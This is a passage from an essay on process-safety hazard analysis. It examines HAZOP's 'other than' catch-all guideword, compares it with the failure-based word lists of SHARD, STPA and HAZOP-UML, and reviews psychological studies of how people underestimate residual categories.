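
In the larger mixture example, strict "other than" described 31 of the 255 wrong outcomes. The residual reading adds the 186 mixed cases that no strict word could describe, which brings "other than" to 217 outcomes, or 85 per cent of the total. These are counts, not probabilities, but they show that "other than" can cover far more outcomes than all the other guidewords together.

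Broad categories can be acceptable. For early design reviews, Lihou recommends stating the function of each piece of equipment so succinctly that one or two deviations cover all possible failures. His example is the chlorination of drinking water, which should kill bacteria and leave a specified amount of chlorine in the water. The two deviations are bacteria in the reservoir and too much chlorine in the supply. This list is incomplete, since water could leave the works free of bacteria but with too little chlorine to deal with later contamination. Lihou can accept some gaps at this stage because a detailed HAZOP follows once the engineers know what equipment they will use. When a catch-all is used in the detailed HAZOP, there is usually no finer study to follow.

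### What a catch-all is good for

Without a catch-all like "other than", someone who thinks of an odd deviation may first have to convince the team which guideword it belongs to. This wastes meeting time, and a shy team member may not bother. A catch-all gives people a reason to mention such ideas and a place to record them.

"Other than" also makes the team ask "what else?" repeatedly, each time about a particular pipe or step. This is much better than asking once for other concerns at the end of the day. Crawley warns that mental fatigue can overtake a team in less than five minutes, after which trying to revive the discussion is probably futile.

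"Other than" can also lead to specific and useful findings. One of IEC's examples in BSI concerns an offshore platform where a general alarm sends people to their muster points and a separate alarm tells them to prepare to abandon the platform. Applying "other than" to the general alarm raises the possibility that the system sounds the second alarm by mistake and some people abandon the platform. The example recommends reviewing the logic so that the second alarm can sound only after the first. This deviation is a complete substitution, and it was easy to find because there was one obvious alternative.

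The same worksheet applies "other than" to the inputs that set off the alarm. It lists the cause as "multiple" and the consequence as "depends on inputs". The comment is that this is unlikely with dedicated shielded circuits, so the worksheet gives a likelihood for a group of events that it doesn't list.

Still, a team can sometimes protect a plant against deviations that nobody has named. In the reactor example, the worksheet lists the consequence of having some other material in the tank for A as "unknown", but marks the position as acceptable because staff identify and analyse the contents of each tanker before it discharges. This seems right, because if the check is reliable, it will stop any wrong material, even one the team has never heard of. Staff only need to establish that the delivery isn't A. A catch-all can therefore be safe without listing what it covers, provided that someone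 can recognise the intended condition and act when it is absent.

### Why the cell is hard to finish

With "no flow", the guideword supplies the deviation and the team looks for causes, whereas with "other than", the team has to think of the deviations first. This difference doesn't settle whether "other than" empties the claim of coverage, because the causes of "no flow" are open-ended too, and no team has listed them all.

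The more important difference is in the consequences. Whatever stops the flow of A, the reactor ends up with too much B and may explode. The team in IEC's example therefore recommends a trip that stops the pump for B when the flow of A is low, which also protects the plant against causes the team missed. The deviations covered by "other than" may have nothing in common except that nobody intended them. A wrong solvent, a wrong destination and an unexpected reaction lead to different accidents and need different safeguards, so a safeguard against the deviations the team thought of may do nothing about the rest.

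The tanker check is a partial exception. It protects against a wrong delivery but not against a substance that enters the tank later through a faulty connection. "Other than A" includes both, so a team that thinks only of deliveries may mistake the check for a safeguard against the whole category.

An example from BSI's text shows how easily a team can close the "other than" category too soon. An operator making a plastic component has to put powder A in a blender. The deviation is that the operator puts it somewhere other than in the correct blender, and the worksheet's comment is that there is currently only one blender. The action is to reconsider if the company proposes to install more. But the procedure also uses a separate mixing vessel, for resin and hardener, and an operator could presumably tip the powder into that. The comment covers only other blenders, of which there are none,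 and leaves out every other place the powder could go.

The team also has no natural stopping point. Discussion may end because no hazards remain or because nobody in the room can think of another, and the worksheet entry will be the same either way.

### "As well as" has the same problem

A defender of "other than" can reply that critics are wrong to single it out, because "as well as" is just as open-ended. Primatech derives both foaming and chemical reaction from "as well as flow". Hydro Tasmania lists contamination, foaming and emulsions of oil and water for the same guideword. In IEC's reactor example, corrosion, erosion, crystallisation and decomposition are among the things that might happen as well as the transfer of A, and the worksheet's only comment is that the team would need more specific details to consider each of them.

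For strict "other than", the reply is correct, and the equivalence is exact in the mixture example. With five possible unintended substances, "as well as" and strict "other than" each describe 31 outcomes. With ten, each would describe 1,023. "Part of" would still describe six, because it depends only on the three intended substances. A team can list everything that might be missing by reading the recipe, but what might be added or substituted depends on things outside it.

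Deleting "other than" wouldn't make HAZOP a closed procedure, because "as well as", another of the seven basic guidewords, also covers an indefinite number of possibilities. In one respect, "as well as" is even harder to deal with. A test that identifies a tanker's contents as A will rule out a wholly different chemical, but it may miss a small amount of contamination unless the laboratory knows what to look for.

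The reply helps the residual reading much less. Both strict phrases give the team something definite to reason from. With "as well as", the intended material is still in the pipe, so the team can ask what it might react with at that temperature or which other lines connect to the pipe. With strict "other than", the team can ask what else the supplier sells or which other tanks are nearby. The residual reading combines those substitutions with unplanned mixtures, forgotten characteristics, other modes of operation and anything else the other guidewords don't cover, and no single line of questioning suits them all.

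### Is it still structured?

Brainstorming is already part of HAZOP. The University of Auckland describes a team that methodically "brainstorms" the design within a structure of guidewords, and includes the traditional rule that members should refrain from criticising one another. It also says that the guidewords ensure that the team explores the design "in every conceivable way". Critics sometimes object that a catch-all turns HAZOP back into brainstorming, but the argument should be about how much of the structure remains when a guideword gives as little direction as "other than" does.

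A good deal does remain. The team is examining one element of one part, and "What else could happen to the oil in this pipe?" is a far better question than "What else could go wrong?" The team's members were also chosen for their different knowledge, and a recorder writes down what they find.

Crawley describes an accident investigation that supports this. After a water tank on an offshore platform collapsed, the investigators tested and rejected several explanations, including overfilling and siphoning. They then carried out a HAZOP on the drawings of the connected systems. When the leader applied one of the guidewords, which Crawley doesn't name, a team member slowly worked out that the slope of the vent line could trap water at its end, blocking the vent and allowing a vacuum to form. The case shows that going through a design systematically can prompt an idea that open discussion has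 missed. However, the investigators already knew that the tank had collapsed, and Crawley thinks an ordinary HAZOP would probably not have found the problem.

So the structure makes a catch-all question more productive and ensures that the team asks it in many places, but it doesn't show how many answers there should be. A record of 200 "other than" cells is good evidence that the leader raised the question 200 times. It is much weaker evidence for a claim of coverage, which requires that the team found what there was to find.

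### Seventy-eight hazards or forty-two

The size of the loss depends on how the hazards divide between named guidewords and the catch-all. Take a plant with 100 hazardous deviations, and a team that finds 90 per cent of those with a named guideword and 30 per cent of the rest. (All the figures are invented.)

| | 20 hazards in the catch-all | 80 hazards in the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| Found under named guidewords | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
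| Found under the catch-all | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| Total found | 78 | 42 |

If r of the 100 hazards are in the catch-all, the team finds 90 − 0.6r of the 100. The team's competence and guidewords are the same in both columns. Both lists have perfect logical coverage, and both worksheets can have an entry or a "no credible deviation" in every cell. The columns differ only in how well the guidewords suit the plant.

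An auditor would struggle to tell the two studies apart from their entries. The worse study has 57 per cent of its findings under "other than", against 8 per cent in the better one, which should raise doubts about the guideword list. But the higher share could just as easily look like diligence, since that team recorded 24 unusual hazards and the other recorded six. The auditor also can't calculate how many hazards were missed without knowing what share of the catch-all hazards the team found. If 24 findings represent 30 per cent of the catch-all, it held 80 hazards. At 60 per cent it held 40, and at 10 per cent it held 240. An ordinary HAZOP doesn't measure this rate, and psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate what a residual category contains.

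The example may overstate how many hazards the second team would find. It assumes that people find 30 per cent of the hazards in a catch-all however large it is, so the team would have to keep going until it had 24 ideas. A team that gives each cell a few minutes might stop at the same six as before, and would then find only 24 of the 100 hazards in total.

A better list could recover much of the loss. If someone found a guideword that described 20 of the 80 unnamed hazards, and the team then found those 20 at the higher rate, the total found would rise from 42 to 54. The list's logical coverage would not change, because the catch-all had already made it complete. This is a good reason to judge a list by what its named words help people find, and to give it no credit for completeness that comes from the catch-all.

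### The catch-all in science

Philosophers of science have met the same difficulty with theories. In his 1970 essay *Scientific Inference*, Abner Shimony used the term "catch-all hypothesis" for the proposition that none of the theories under consideration is true. Adding it makes any list of theories exhaustive, which helps in Bayesian reasoning, where the probabilities have to add up to one. But the catch-all makes no definite predictions.

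Suppose a scientist gives two theories a probability of 45 per cent each and leaves 10 per cent for the catch-all, "neither of these". An experiment then produces a result that had a 20 per cent chance on the first theory and a 10 per cent chance on the second. To update the probability of the first theory, the scientist also needs the chance of that result if both theories are false. If that chance was zero, the probability of the first theory rises to 67 per cent. If it was 100 per cent, the probability falls to 38 per cent. The catch-all doesn't specify that chance, much as "other than A" doesn't specify the consequences of a wrong delivery.

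In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford uses the history of science to argue that the catch-all often contains something important. He finds that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of while failing to conceive of alternatives that their evidence supported about as well, and that later scientists accepted. His main cases are the theories of heredity of Darwin, Galton and Weismann. Even though all three were able and had thought hard about the subject, their failure to think of an alternative was poor evidence that there wasn't one. The same caution applies when an experienced HAZOP team leaves "other than" empty.

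The comparison between engineers and scientists fails in two ways. A scientist is normally looking for one true theory, but a plant can have dozens of unnamed hazards at once, so finding one is little evidence of whether others remain. Engineers also have an advantage, because they can act on "none of the above" without knowing what the alternative is. It is a good reason to turn away a tanker, even though it would be useless as a theory of heredity.

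## Do word lists built on a theory of failure do better?

An analyst can build a word list by starting with a theory of what a system does, working out every way it could fail to do it, and naming each one. Lists built this way have a clearer argument for logical coverage than the general-purpose standard guidewords, and they have a separate category for unwanted actions. But they still have one very broad category, for output that arrives when it should but has the wrong content, and the theory offers little help in deciding what to look for there.

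### A service has a value and a time

Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) is a version of HAZOP that researchers at the University of York developed for software in the mid-1990s. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, describes how he arrived at its guidewords. Process engineers had refined the standard list over about thirty years, and Pumfrey accepted that an experienced team could use it to find an acceptably complete set of hazards in a new chemical plant. He was much less sure how, or whether, the words would apply to software, so he turned to computer scientists' research on how systems fail.

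That research treats a system as a provider of services, where a service is a particular value delivered at a particular time or within a set interval. In the classification by Ezhilchelvan and Shrivastava, an omission means that no service arrives, a value failure means that the wrong value arrives in the right interval, and a timing failure means that the right value arrives outside it. An "emission" failure is an expected response with the wrong value, the wrong time or both. The last class, "Byzantine", includes every way a component can fail, so this theory of failure also has a catch-all.

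Bondavalli and Simoncini classify failures of value and timing separately. A delivery can be early, late or infinitely late, and its value can be coarsely wrong, which the recipient can detect, or subtly wrong, which the recipient can't. Pumfrey chose their scheme because a designer deciding how to handle a failure needs to know whether anything will detect it.

Pumfrey then had to add a class, "commission", for outputs that a faulty system produces when a working one would have produced none, such as a command to brake when the driver hasn't touched the pedal. Ezhilchelvan and Shrivastava would presumably put these in the Byzantine class, since their other classes concern services that somebody expects. It is a little worrying that neither scheme had a named place for such an obvious kind of dangerous failure, given that the point of starting from a theory is to avoid such gaps.

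### From six classes to five words

Pumfrey now had six classes: omission, commission, early, late, and the two kinds of wrong value. He first tried to make them more precise. For each flow of information in a design, the analyst would look up a set of guidewords based on the type of data and how the software passed it on. For a number that one process writes to a shared store and others read, the guidewords were "no update", "unwanted update", "old data", "incorrect in range" and "out of range".

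This worked well enough in a small trial on a frigate's gun control system, where Pumfrey and two engineers produced about seventy entries. The next trial, on an avionics subsystem, went badly. A team of five argued over the tailored words and kept revising them when they didn't fit a case, and after each revision the team had to go back over pages they had already finished. After two days they had agreed on the analysis of seven flows. Pumfrey also blames the slow progress on confusing design documents and many questions that nobody in the room could answer. The team did confirm a suspected hazard that was missing from the system's earlier hazard analysis.

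Pumfrey concluded that the tailored table was more of a hindrance than a help. Analysts in the early trials had thought of important deviations that did not fit in it. The avionics team wanted to work directly from the six classes, and expected each class to suggest several deviations specific to the flow they were analysing. They thought that the standard HAZOP words were less relevant to software and that a longer list would be more of a burden. *Experience with the application of HAZOP to computer-based systems* (McDermid, Nicholson and colleagues, 1995), which Pumfrey co-wrote, raises several concerns about the traditional team approach and presents SHARD as an alternative.

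The last change to the words came after two researchers spent about 300 hours on a computer-assisted braking system and recorded 73 deviations across nine flows. They noticed that omissions and late messages, like wrong values, can be detectable or undetectable. Pumfrey therefore merged the two kinds of wrong value and had analysts record detection separately.

| SHARD guideword | Meaning | Further prompts |
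|---|---|---|
| Omission | No communication takes place | Total or partial; once, repeatedly or periodically |
| Commission | A communication takes place when none should | Repeated; spurious |
| Early | The communication comes too soon | By the clock; relative to other events |
| Late | The communication comes too late | By the clock; relative to other events |
| Value | The information is wrong | None |

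The empty cell is deliberate. Value deviations, Pumfrey writes, are "so application specific that no additional generic prompts have been identified".

### What the service model proves

The argument for logical coverage can be reconstructed by comparing the messages that should pass along a flow with those that do. If an intended message never arrives, it's an omission. If it arrives, its time may be wrong (early or late), its content may be wrong (value), or both or neither may be wrong. Any message that doesn't match an intended one is a commission. This is a better argument than anyone offers for the standard list, because it gives a reason for having exactly these categories.

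Logically, two of the five words, omission and commission, are enough, as two words were for mixtures. The other three are there to help people search. In Pumfrey's fourth trial, two missile launchers at opposite ends of a frigate exchanged messages to avoid firing at the same time and sending missiles across each other's paths. The analysts debated how to classify a garbled exchange. Pumfrey points out that omission and commission can describe any corrupted sequence, whereas the timing words alone sometimes can't. The same reasoning extends to content, since a message with the wrong value is the omission of the right message and the commission of a wrong one.

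Pumfrey claims much less for the guidewords than their logic might seem to allow. After some confusion in the missile trial, he distinguished the deviations that are possible, which only a "perfect observer" could list, from those a team suggests when using the guidewords. The suggested set will include some impossible deviations and "almost certainly exclude some which are possible". He also warns that a team may become complacent and think "we've done all the guide words so we must have thought of everything".

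The proof covers one flow at a time, so it also depends on the diagram showing all the flows. A message sent to the wrong recipient is an omission on one flow and a commission on another, but if the design has no line between the sender and the wrong recipient, analysts have nowhere to record the commission. Pumfrey's trial of SHARD on an object-oriented design notation was unsuccessful partly because the notation doesn't require designers to draw every data flow, so the analysts had to search the supporting documents for the missing ones. In the braking system, some critical information depended on how the operating system scheduled tasks and how the processors exchanged votes, so analysts couldn't study the application software separately from the hardware and operating system, as Pumfrey had first assumed they could.

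### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at MIT, is based on control instead of services. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, presents safety as a control problem. The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis, including the hazards to prevent, and then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what. The next steps are to identify unsafe control actions and to work out how they could come about. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

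- The controller doesn't provide it, and this leads to a hazard.
- The controller provides it, and this leads to a hazard.
- The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

In the refuelling example from the start, the crew has a pushbutton that stops the pump, so "stop the pump" is a control action. If the crew doesn't provide it, or provides it too late, the receiving tank overflows. The ministry's HAZOP sheet doesn't include this overflow, but it would be one of the first things an analyst using STPA wrote down, provided that a fuel spill is on the list of hazards.

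In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2013) described the use of STPA up to then as ad hoc, without rigorous procedures. He set out a formal structure and a systematic two-part procedure. The first part covers control actions that a controller provides in a state where the action is hazardous, and the second covers those that it doesn't provide in a state where inaction is hazardous.

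This division is exhaustive because at any moment a controller either provides an action or doesn't. The two timing categories are logically redundant if the analyst considers every moment. A late command is absent when the system needs it, and may be present when it has become dangerous. An action that stops too soon is absent for the rest of the time it is needed. So STPA's four categories reduce to two, which closely resemble omission and commission.

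### Complete for which contexts?

The most important word in Thomas's procedure is "state". In one example, he builds tables of the contexts in which an automated train door controller might or might not give the command to open the doors. In a simplified version, a context consists of three facts: whether the train is moving, whether the doors are aligned with a platform, and whether there is an emergency on board. That makes eight contexts. For each one, the analyst asks whether opening the doors would be hazardous and whether leaving them shut would be, which gives 16 questions. Opening the doors is hazardous when the train is moving, and keeping them shut is hazardous when the train has stopped and there is a fire on board.

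Answering all 16 questions covers only the cases the table can represent. Suppose the train has stopped between stations during a fire and another train is approaching on the next track. Opening the doors on that side may be as dangerous as leaving them shut, but the table has no row for this because nobody included the other train. Adding that fact doubles the number of questions to 32. Ten yes-or-no facts would produce 2,048 questions, and Thomas devotes a chapter to keeping such tables manageable through abstraction, logical simplification and computer tools.

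The four categories are therefore complete only if the analyst has listed every relevant hazard, every controller and control action, and every feature of the context that could make an action dangerous. Taylor's 1973 caution that an analysis is complete only with respect to a particular model applies here. Thomas, in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, lists completeness and consistency checks among the advantages of formalising STPA. A computer can check that every row of the table has an answer, but it can't check that the table has every column it needs.

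The categories also describe only what a controller does. A controller can give a safe command that is never carried out, perhaps because a valve has stuck. Thomas covers this separately, in his procedure for finding the causes of accidents. A claim that the four categories are complete therefore covers only unsafe commands, not all the ways a system can become hazardous.

This still improves on a fixed list of HAZOP parameters in one important respect, because the analyst knows that a missing column must be a fact about the world that changes whether this command is safe. That gives the analyst something more specific to look for than a parameter that might deviate in some way.

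### Taking the parameters from a diagram's grammar

Guiochet (2016) writes in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* that HAZOP has no systematic method for adapting the guidewords to a new domain, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them. For robots that share space with people, he keeps the standard guidewords and takes the items they apply to from the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for describing software and other systems.

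UML has a formal definition, or metamodel, that specifies what each diagram can contain. Guiochet took three types of diagram: use cases (the tasks a system performs for people), sequence diagrams (the messages that pass between people and the system) and state machines (the system's modes and the transitions between them). He used the metamodel to identify the attributes that could deviate. A message, for example, has an order relative to other messages, a time, a sender and receiver, a condition for sending it, and arguments (the data it carries). He paired each attribute with the IEC guidewords, wrote a general interpretation for each pair that made sense, and removed many of the duplicates.

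One of his robots is a motorised walking frame that helps frail patients stand up. Its "standing up" task has nine conditions, such as the robot being in front of the patient and the battery having enough charge. Six guidewords apply to each condition, so there are 54 deviations to consider. When "no" is applied to the battery condition, the robot starts to lift the patient without enough charge to finish, and the patient may fall. The recommendation is to work out the worst-case power consumption beforehand. When "other than" is applied, the robot is charged but behaves as if its battery were flat and doesn't start, which confuses the patient but does no harm.

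Because Guiochet gives "other than" a separate meaning for each attribute, one can see where it remains open-ended.

| Attribute | Meaning of "other than" | Alternatives to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The system judges it true when it is false, or the reverse | One |
| Destination state | A transition leads to the wrong state | The other states in the diagram |
| Receiver of a message | The message goes to the wrong object | The other objects in the diagram |
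| Order of messages | An unexpected message is sent | No fixed number |
| Action | A different action takes place | No fixed number |

The walking frame's state machine has nine states, so each transition has eight wrong destinations, and an analyst can check them all. But the analyst can't get a similar list of unexpected actions from the diagram.

The tables also have a gap. For the arguments of a message, "more" and "less" mean that a value is too high or too low, while "other than" means that their type or number differs from what the receiver expects. Suppose the robot loads one patient's settings while another patient is holding the handles. The message has the right number and type of arguments, and a patient's name can't be too high or too low. Read literally, none of Guiochet's words for arguments describes this error. A sensible analyst would still file it under "other than", but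 only by going back to the catch-all meaning that the table had replaced.

Guiochet says that it is impossible to prove formally that the words are sufficient, so he relies on experience from three projects, each with one main analyst. He also says that no single technique finds every hazard, and that his method concentrates on hazards from the robot's tasks and its interactions with people. The figures below combine the use cases and sequence diagrams.

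| Project | Deviations considered | Deviations interpreted | Share | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS, a mobile robot arm for factories | 1,694 | 768 | 45% | 21 |
| MIRAS, the walking frame | 993 | 297 | 30% | 16 |
| SAPHARI, a later factory robot | 2,520 | 152 | 6% | 28 |

The analyst who found a meaning for the smallest share of deviations identified the most hazards. With one analyst per project, we can't separate the effect of the person from that of the robot or the diagrams. But the figures are still a reason not to treat the number of cells as a measure of search coverage, even when the cells come from a formal definition. Each study took less than half a month of one person's time, so the number of combinations was manageable.

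### Is "wrong value" a catch-all?

Matching the lists against one another shows where each puts errors of content. The correspondence is rough.

| Standard guidewords | SHARD | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| No | Omission | Not provided |
| As well as, for an extra event | Commission | Provided |
| Early, late, before, after | Early, late | Too early, too late, wrong order |
| More or less, for duration | Early or late, for the end of the event | Stopped too soon, applied too long |
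| More, less, part of, reverse and other than, for content | Value | Provided |

SHARD's "value" combines five of the standard guidewords. Unlike the residual "other than", it has its own definition (a message arrived and its content was wrong), so an analyst can decide whether a deviation belongs there without first ruling out the other words. It is therefore not strictly a catch-all, but it is at least as open-ended as "other than", and a team that uses it loses the reminder that a number might have the wrong sign or half a record might be missing.

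STPA's "provided" is even broader in one way, since it includes both a command that should never have been given and a legitimate command with the wrong content. This hardly matters for a command like "open the doors", which has no content to get wrong, because the analyst only needs to vary the context. For "steer to this angle" or "follow this route", the analyst also has to vary the command, and a table of contexts doesn't help with that unless someone divides the possible commands into groups.

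Pumfrey's experience suggests this is hard to fix by adding words. His tailored table subdivided wrong values, for instance into those inside and outside the permitted range, but the avionics team found such tight definitions constraining. Specific words hinder analysts when a case doesn't fit, although general words leave them the hard part of the analysis.

Sometimes the analysts don't have to list the wrong values. Pumfrey also worked on a cockpit display whose one critical hazard was continuing to show the pilot incorrect flight information. The system read back what it had sent to the screen, calculated which input should have produced that picture, and compared the result with the actual input. If they differed, it blanked the screen and handed over to a standby unit. This check protects against wrong pictures that nobody had imagined, just as testing a tanker's contents protects against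 unknown chemicals. The check works only because the system has an independent record of the right answer.

Where no such check is available, an analyst can assume the worst. The same cockpit computers ran critical and less critical software on shared processors. Pumfrey and his colleagues assumed that the less critical software would interfere with the critical software in the worst possible way, and looked for an argument that the system would still be safe. If they could find one, no later change to the less critical software could undermine it. For a digital telephone exchange, where nobody can trace the effect of every corrupted sound, Pumfrey suggests treating each damaged conversation as a call to the emergency services. Assumptions like these cover every failure in the category, but they lead to over-design for most of them.

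### What a hazard or a service adds to the search

Defenders of these lists can argue that "value" and "provided", though broad, guide a search better than "other than" does. An analyst who asks about a wrong value knows which message is involved, what receives it and how the receiver uses it. In Pumfrey's example, a car's speed sensor supplies both the engine management system and the gearbox controller. An inaccurate speed has little effect on the engine, so the analyst can dismiss every wrong value there in one line. Its effect on the gearbox is unpredictable and may include selecting the wrong gear, so wrong values deserve attention there.

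SHARD saves this kind of effort systematically by having the analyst start with the system's outputs and work backwards. If no failure of an output is hazardous, the internal flows that contribute only to that output need hardly any analysis. Analysts in Pumfrey's trials also found it easier to suggest the causes of a deviation than its effects, except at the outputs, where the effects are usually obvious.

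Some of this benefit comes from the order of work, so a team using the standard guidewords could get that part too. Pumfrey's comparison with functional failure analysis, a method common in aerospace, is more relevant to the words themselves. That method has three prompts: a function isn't provided, is provided when not required, or is provided incorrectly. Pumfrey calls the third an awkward "catch all". He reports that software engineers most often take it to mean a wrong value, and so leave out timing altogether. SHARD's "early" and "late" prevent that mistake. This is good evidence for giving timing its own words, but it doesn't favour SHARD over a standard HAZOP, because IEC's list has timing words too.

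The avionics trial allowed a small direct comparison with an earlier functional failure analysis. For the few flows it covered, the SHARD study found all the safety-related failures that the earlier analysis had found, and made the connections between them clearer. However, some of the same people had worked on both. Pumfrey explains that a better test is difficult because if different people apply the two methods, any difference in the results may be due to the people. If the same people apply both, they carry ideas from the first into the second. A full comparison on a real project would also mean paying for the development twice.

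In another trial, at British Aerospace Airbus, Chris Harper used SHARD on a partly completed design and found a problem that the project team found only when they tested the equipment on a rig. The analysis cost less than 4% as much as the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey says that this one discovery distorts the figures. The trial also doesn't show whether a standard HAZOP would have found the problem.

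An STPA analyst looks for commands that lead to hazards already on the list, and so may miss a hazard that was left off it. In the refuelling example, if the list contained fire and injury but not pollution, the analyst could see that a late "stop" would spill fuel over the deck but judge the spill by the fire risk alone. A HAZOP team starts with the deviation and asks what would follow, so it might discover the missing hazard.

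## How well do people fill a catch-all category?

An analyst who reaches "value" or "other than" has to think of what belongs there and then decide when to stop. Psychologists have mostly studied how large people think an "everything else" category is, which is a related but different problem. In the best-known experiment, people assigned only about a third of what they should have to that category, and experts assigned about half. Fewer experiments have asked people to list the contents themselves, which is closer to a HAZOP. Those suggest that prompts help, but mainly with the things they name.

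### A car that will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew up a fault tree for a car that fails to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". They asked people how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. One group of 93 saw the full tree. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The causes of car trouble were the same for everyone, so the missing branches' share should have moved to "all other problems".

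| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge insufficient | 26.4% | 43.2% | Removed |
| Starting system defective | 19.5% | Removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system defective | 19.3% | 30.9% | Removed |
| Ignition system defective | 14.4% | Removed | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | Removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5.1% | Removed | 7.3% |
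| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Their answers for the first pruned tree are almost what you would get by assuming that the removed causes don't exist. Deleting those three branches from the full tree and scaling the rest up to 100 gives the battery 43 per cent, the fuel system 32, other engine problems 12 and "all other problems" 13. The second group did a little better, giving "all other problems" 23 per cent when the same calculation gives 17.

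The researchers also tried a pruned tree on experienced garage mechanics, whose estimate for "all other problems" was roughly half of what it should have been. The improvement was surprisingly small, given that the mechanics dealt with the missing causes, such as starter motor and ignition system faults, at work.

The "should have been" row compares one group's answers with another's, not with garage records. The experiment therefore shows only that people are inconsistent, and the full-tree group could be the one that was wrong. That is hard to believe when the other group's tree left out the battery, but the possibility matters more in later experiments, where the catch-all contains things nobody can easily check.

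Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail under the tree's branches had little effect, while splitting one branch into two raised its perceived importance. If the same holds for a HAZOP worksheet, people will give more weight to a deviation with its own row than to one in a long note under "other than".

### Forgotten, or filed somewhere else?

The obvious explanation is that causes the tree doesn't mention don't come to mind (availability), so people leave them out of their estimates. Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, proposed more charitably that the branches are ambiguous, so a person who sees no branch for the battery may count a flat battery as a defect of the starting system. People may also trust the tree, assuming that a competent person drew it and left out only rare problems.

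Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, set out to test all three explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed people generating causes of the fault, to isolate the effect of availability.

Which explanation is right matters a good deal for HAZOP. If ambiguity explains the shortfall, people considered the flat battery but put it in an odd place, like a deviation recorded under the wrong guideword. If availability explains it, nobody considered the flat battery at all. The shortfall in the table is the same size either way, so it doesn't measure the proportion of causes that people forgot. Trust in the tree would be a separate problem for HAZOP, because its guideword list comes from an international standard.

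A fourth explanation isn't specific to cars. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argue that people start by assigning equal probability to every category in front of them, then adjust too little for what they know. They call the result partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. Their five studies found it for separate events and for continuous quantities, and they argue that availability, ambiguity and the experimenter's apparent expectations can't fully account for it.

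Equal shares can't fully explain the car experiment either. A tree with four branches gives each one 25 per cent. A compromise between 25 and the correct 46.8 would fall between the two, but the first pruned group's estimate was 14.0. Something else must have lowered the estimate, and both availability and ambiguity would do that.

### Spelling out the contents

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general theory in *Support Theory* (1994). People, on this account, attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is roughly how strong the case for it seems. The judged probability of hypothesis A rather than its alternative B is then

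P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

"Unpacking" a description, by spelling out what it includes, tends to increase its support. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the named guidewords have a support of 8 and "something else" has 1, so a team gives "something else" 11 per cent. If somebody lists a few concrete possibilities under "something else" and its support rises to 3, its share rises to 3/11, or 27 per cent, even though the plant hasn't changed. If the named guidewords are unpacked instead, and their support rises to 16 while "something else" stays at 1, the share of "something else" falls to 6 per cent.

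In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford students estimated a 58 per cent probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, their estimates were 22, 18 and 33 per cent, which add up to 73. The same happened with unnatural causes, which students put at 32 per cent as a whole, while their estimates for the separate parts added up to 53.

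The catch-all was the largest of the three natural categories here, so people don't always give "other" a token share. Everyone knows that there are many diseases, even if they can't name them, but a person looking at a pruned car tree has no similar reminder of what is missing. A HAZOP team studying a familiar kind of plant may know that there are many possibilities it hasn't listed, while a team studying a new kind of system is more likely to have nothing to remind it of them.

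According to *Support Theory*, the parts exceed the whole by less when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities, but the effect was still large in the car experiment, which asked for frequencies. Support theory predicts that the judged probabilities of a hypothesis and its only alternative add up to 100 per cent, but Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) found an exception. They asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others how likely it was that petrol freezes at a lower temperature than alcohol. The average answers added up to less than 100 per cent. It seems that people can underrate both possibilities when they know little about either.

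### The rest of the world

The closest thing to a HAZOP catch-all in this literature comes from search and rescue. When someone goes missing in the woods, planners draw a search area, divide it into segments and give each one a probability. They also have to give some probability to the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the search area. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, says searches most often fail to find a lost person in reasonable time because the person left the search area and the planners were too slow to extend it.

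Hill interviewed 32 men at a search and rescue conference, all with formal training in search planning. They had planned between 1 and 200 searches each, with an average of 26. He showed each man a map of a 29-square-kilometre search area, bounded mostly by water, where a deer hunter had gone missing. The men first estimated the chances that the hunter was inside the area and outside it. Half then judged five segments within the area, one at a time, while the other half judged five places where the hunter could have got out. Finally, all of them repeated their original estimates.

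| | Outside the area, first estimate | Sum of the five separate estimates | Outside the area, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners who judged the five exits | 19% | 72% | 22% |
| Planners who judged the five segments | 16% | 107% (for inside the area) | 14% |

The two groups' estimates moved in opposite directions, as support theory predicts. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038) but small. Only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the possibility they had just examined.

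In the middle column, the planners who looked at the exits gave them probabilities that added up to 72 per cent on average, but a moment later they put the total at 22 per cent. The sums varied enormously between planners. Hill made up the hunter, so there is no true answer to show whether the separate figures were far too high or the overall figure was far too low. Hill cites a similar result from a study by Redelmeier and colleagues, in which physicians' probabilities for the possible outcomes of one heart patient added up to 164 per cent on average. Listing what a catch-all contains may therefore make people take it more seriously without making them any better at estimating its size.

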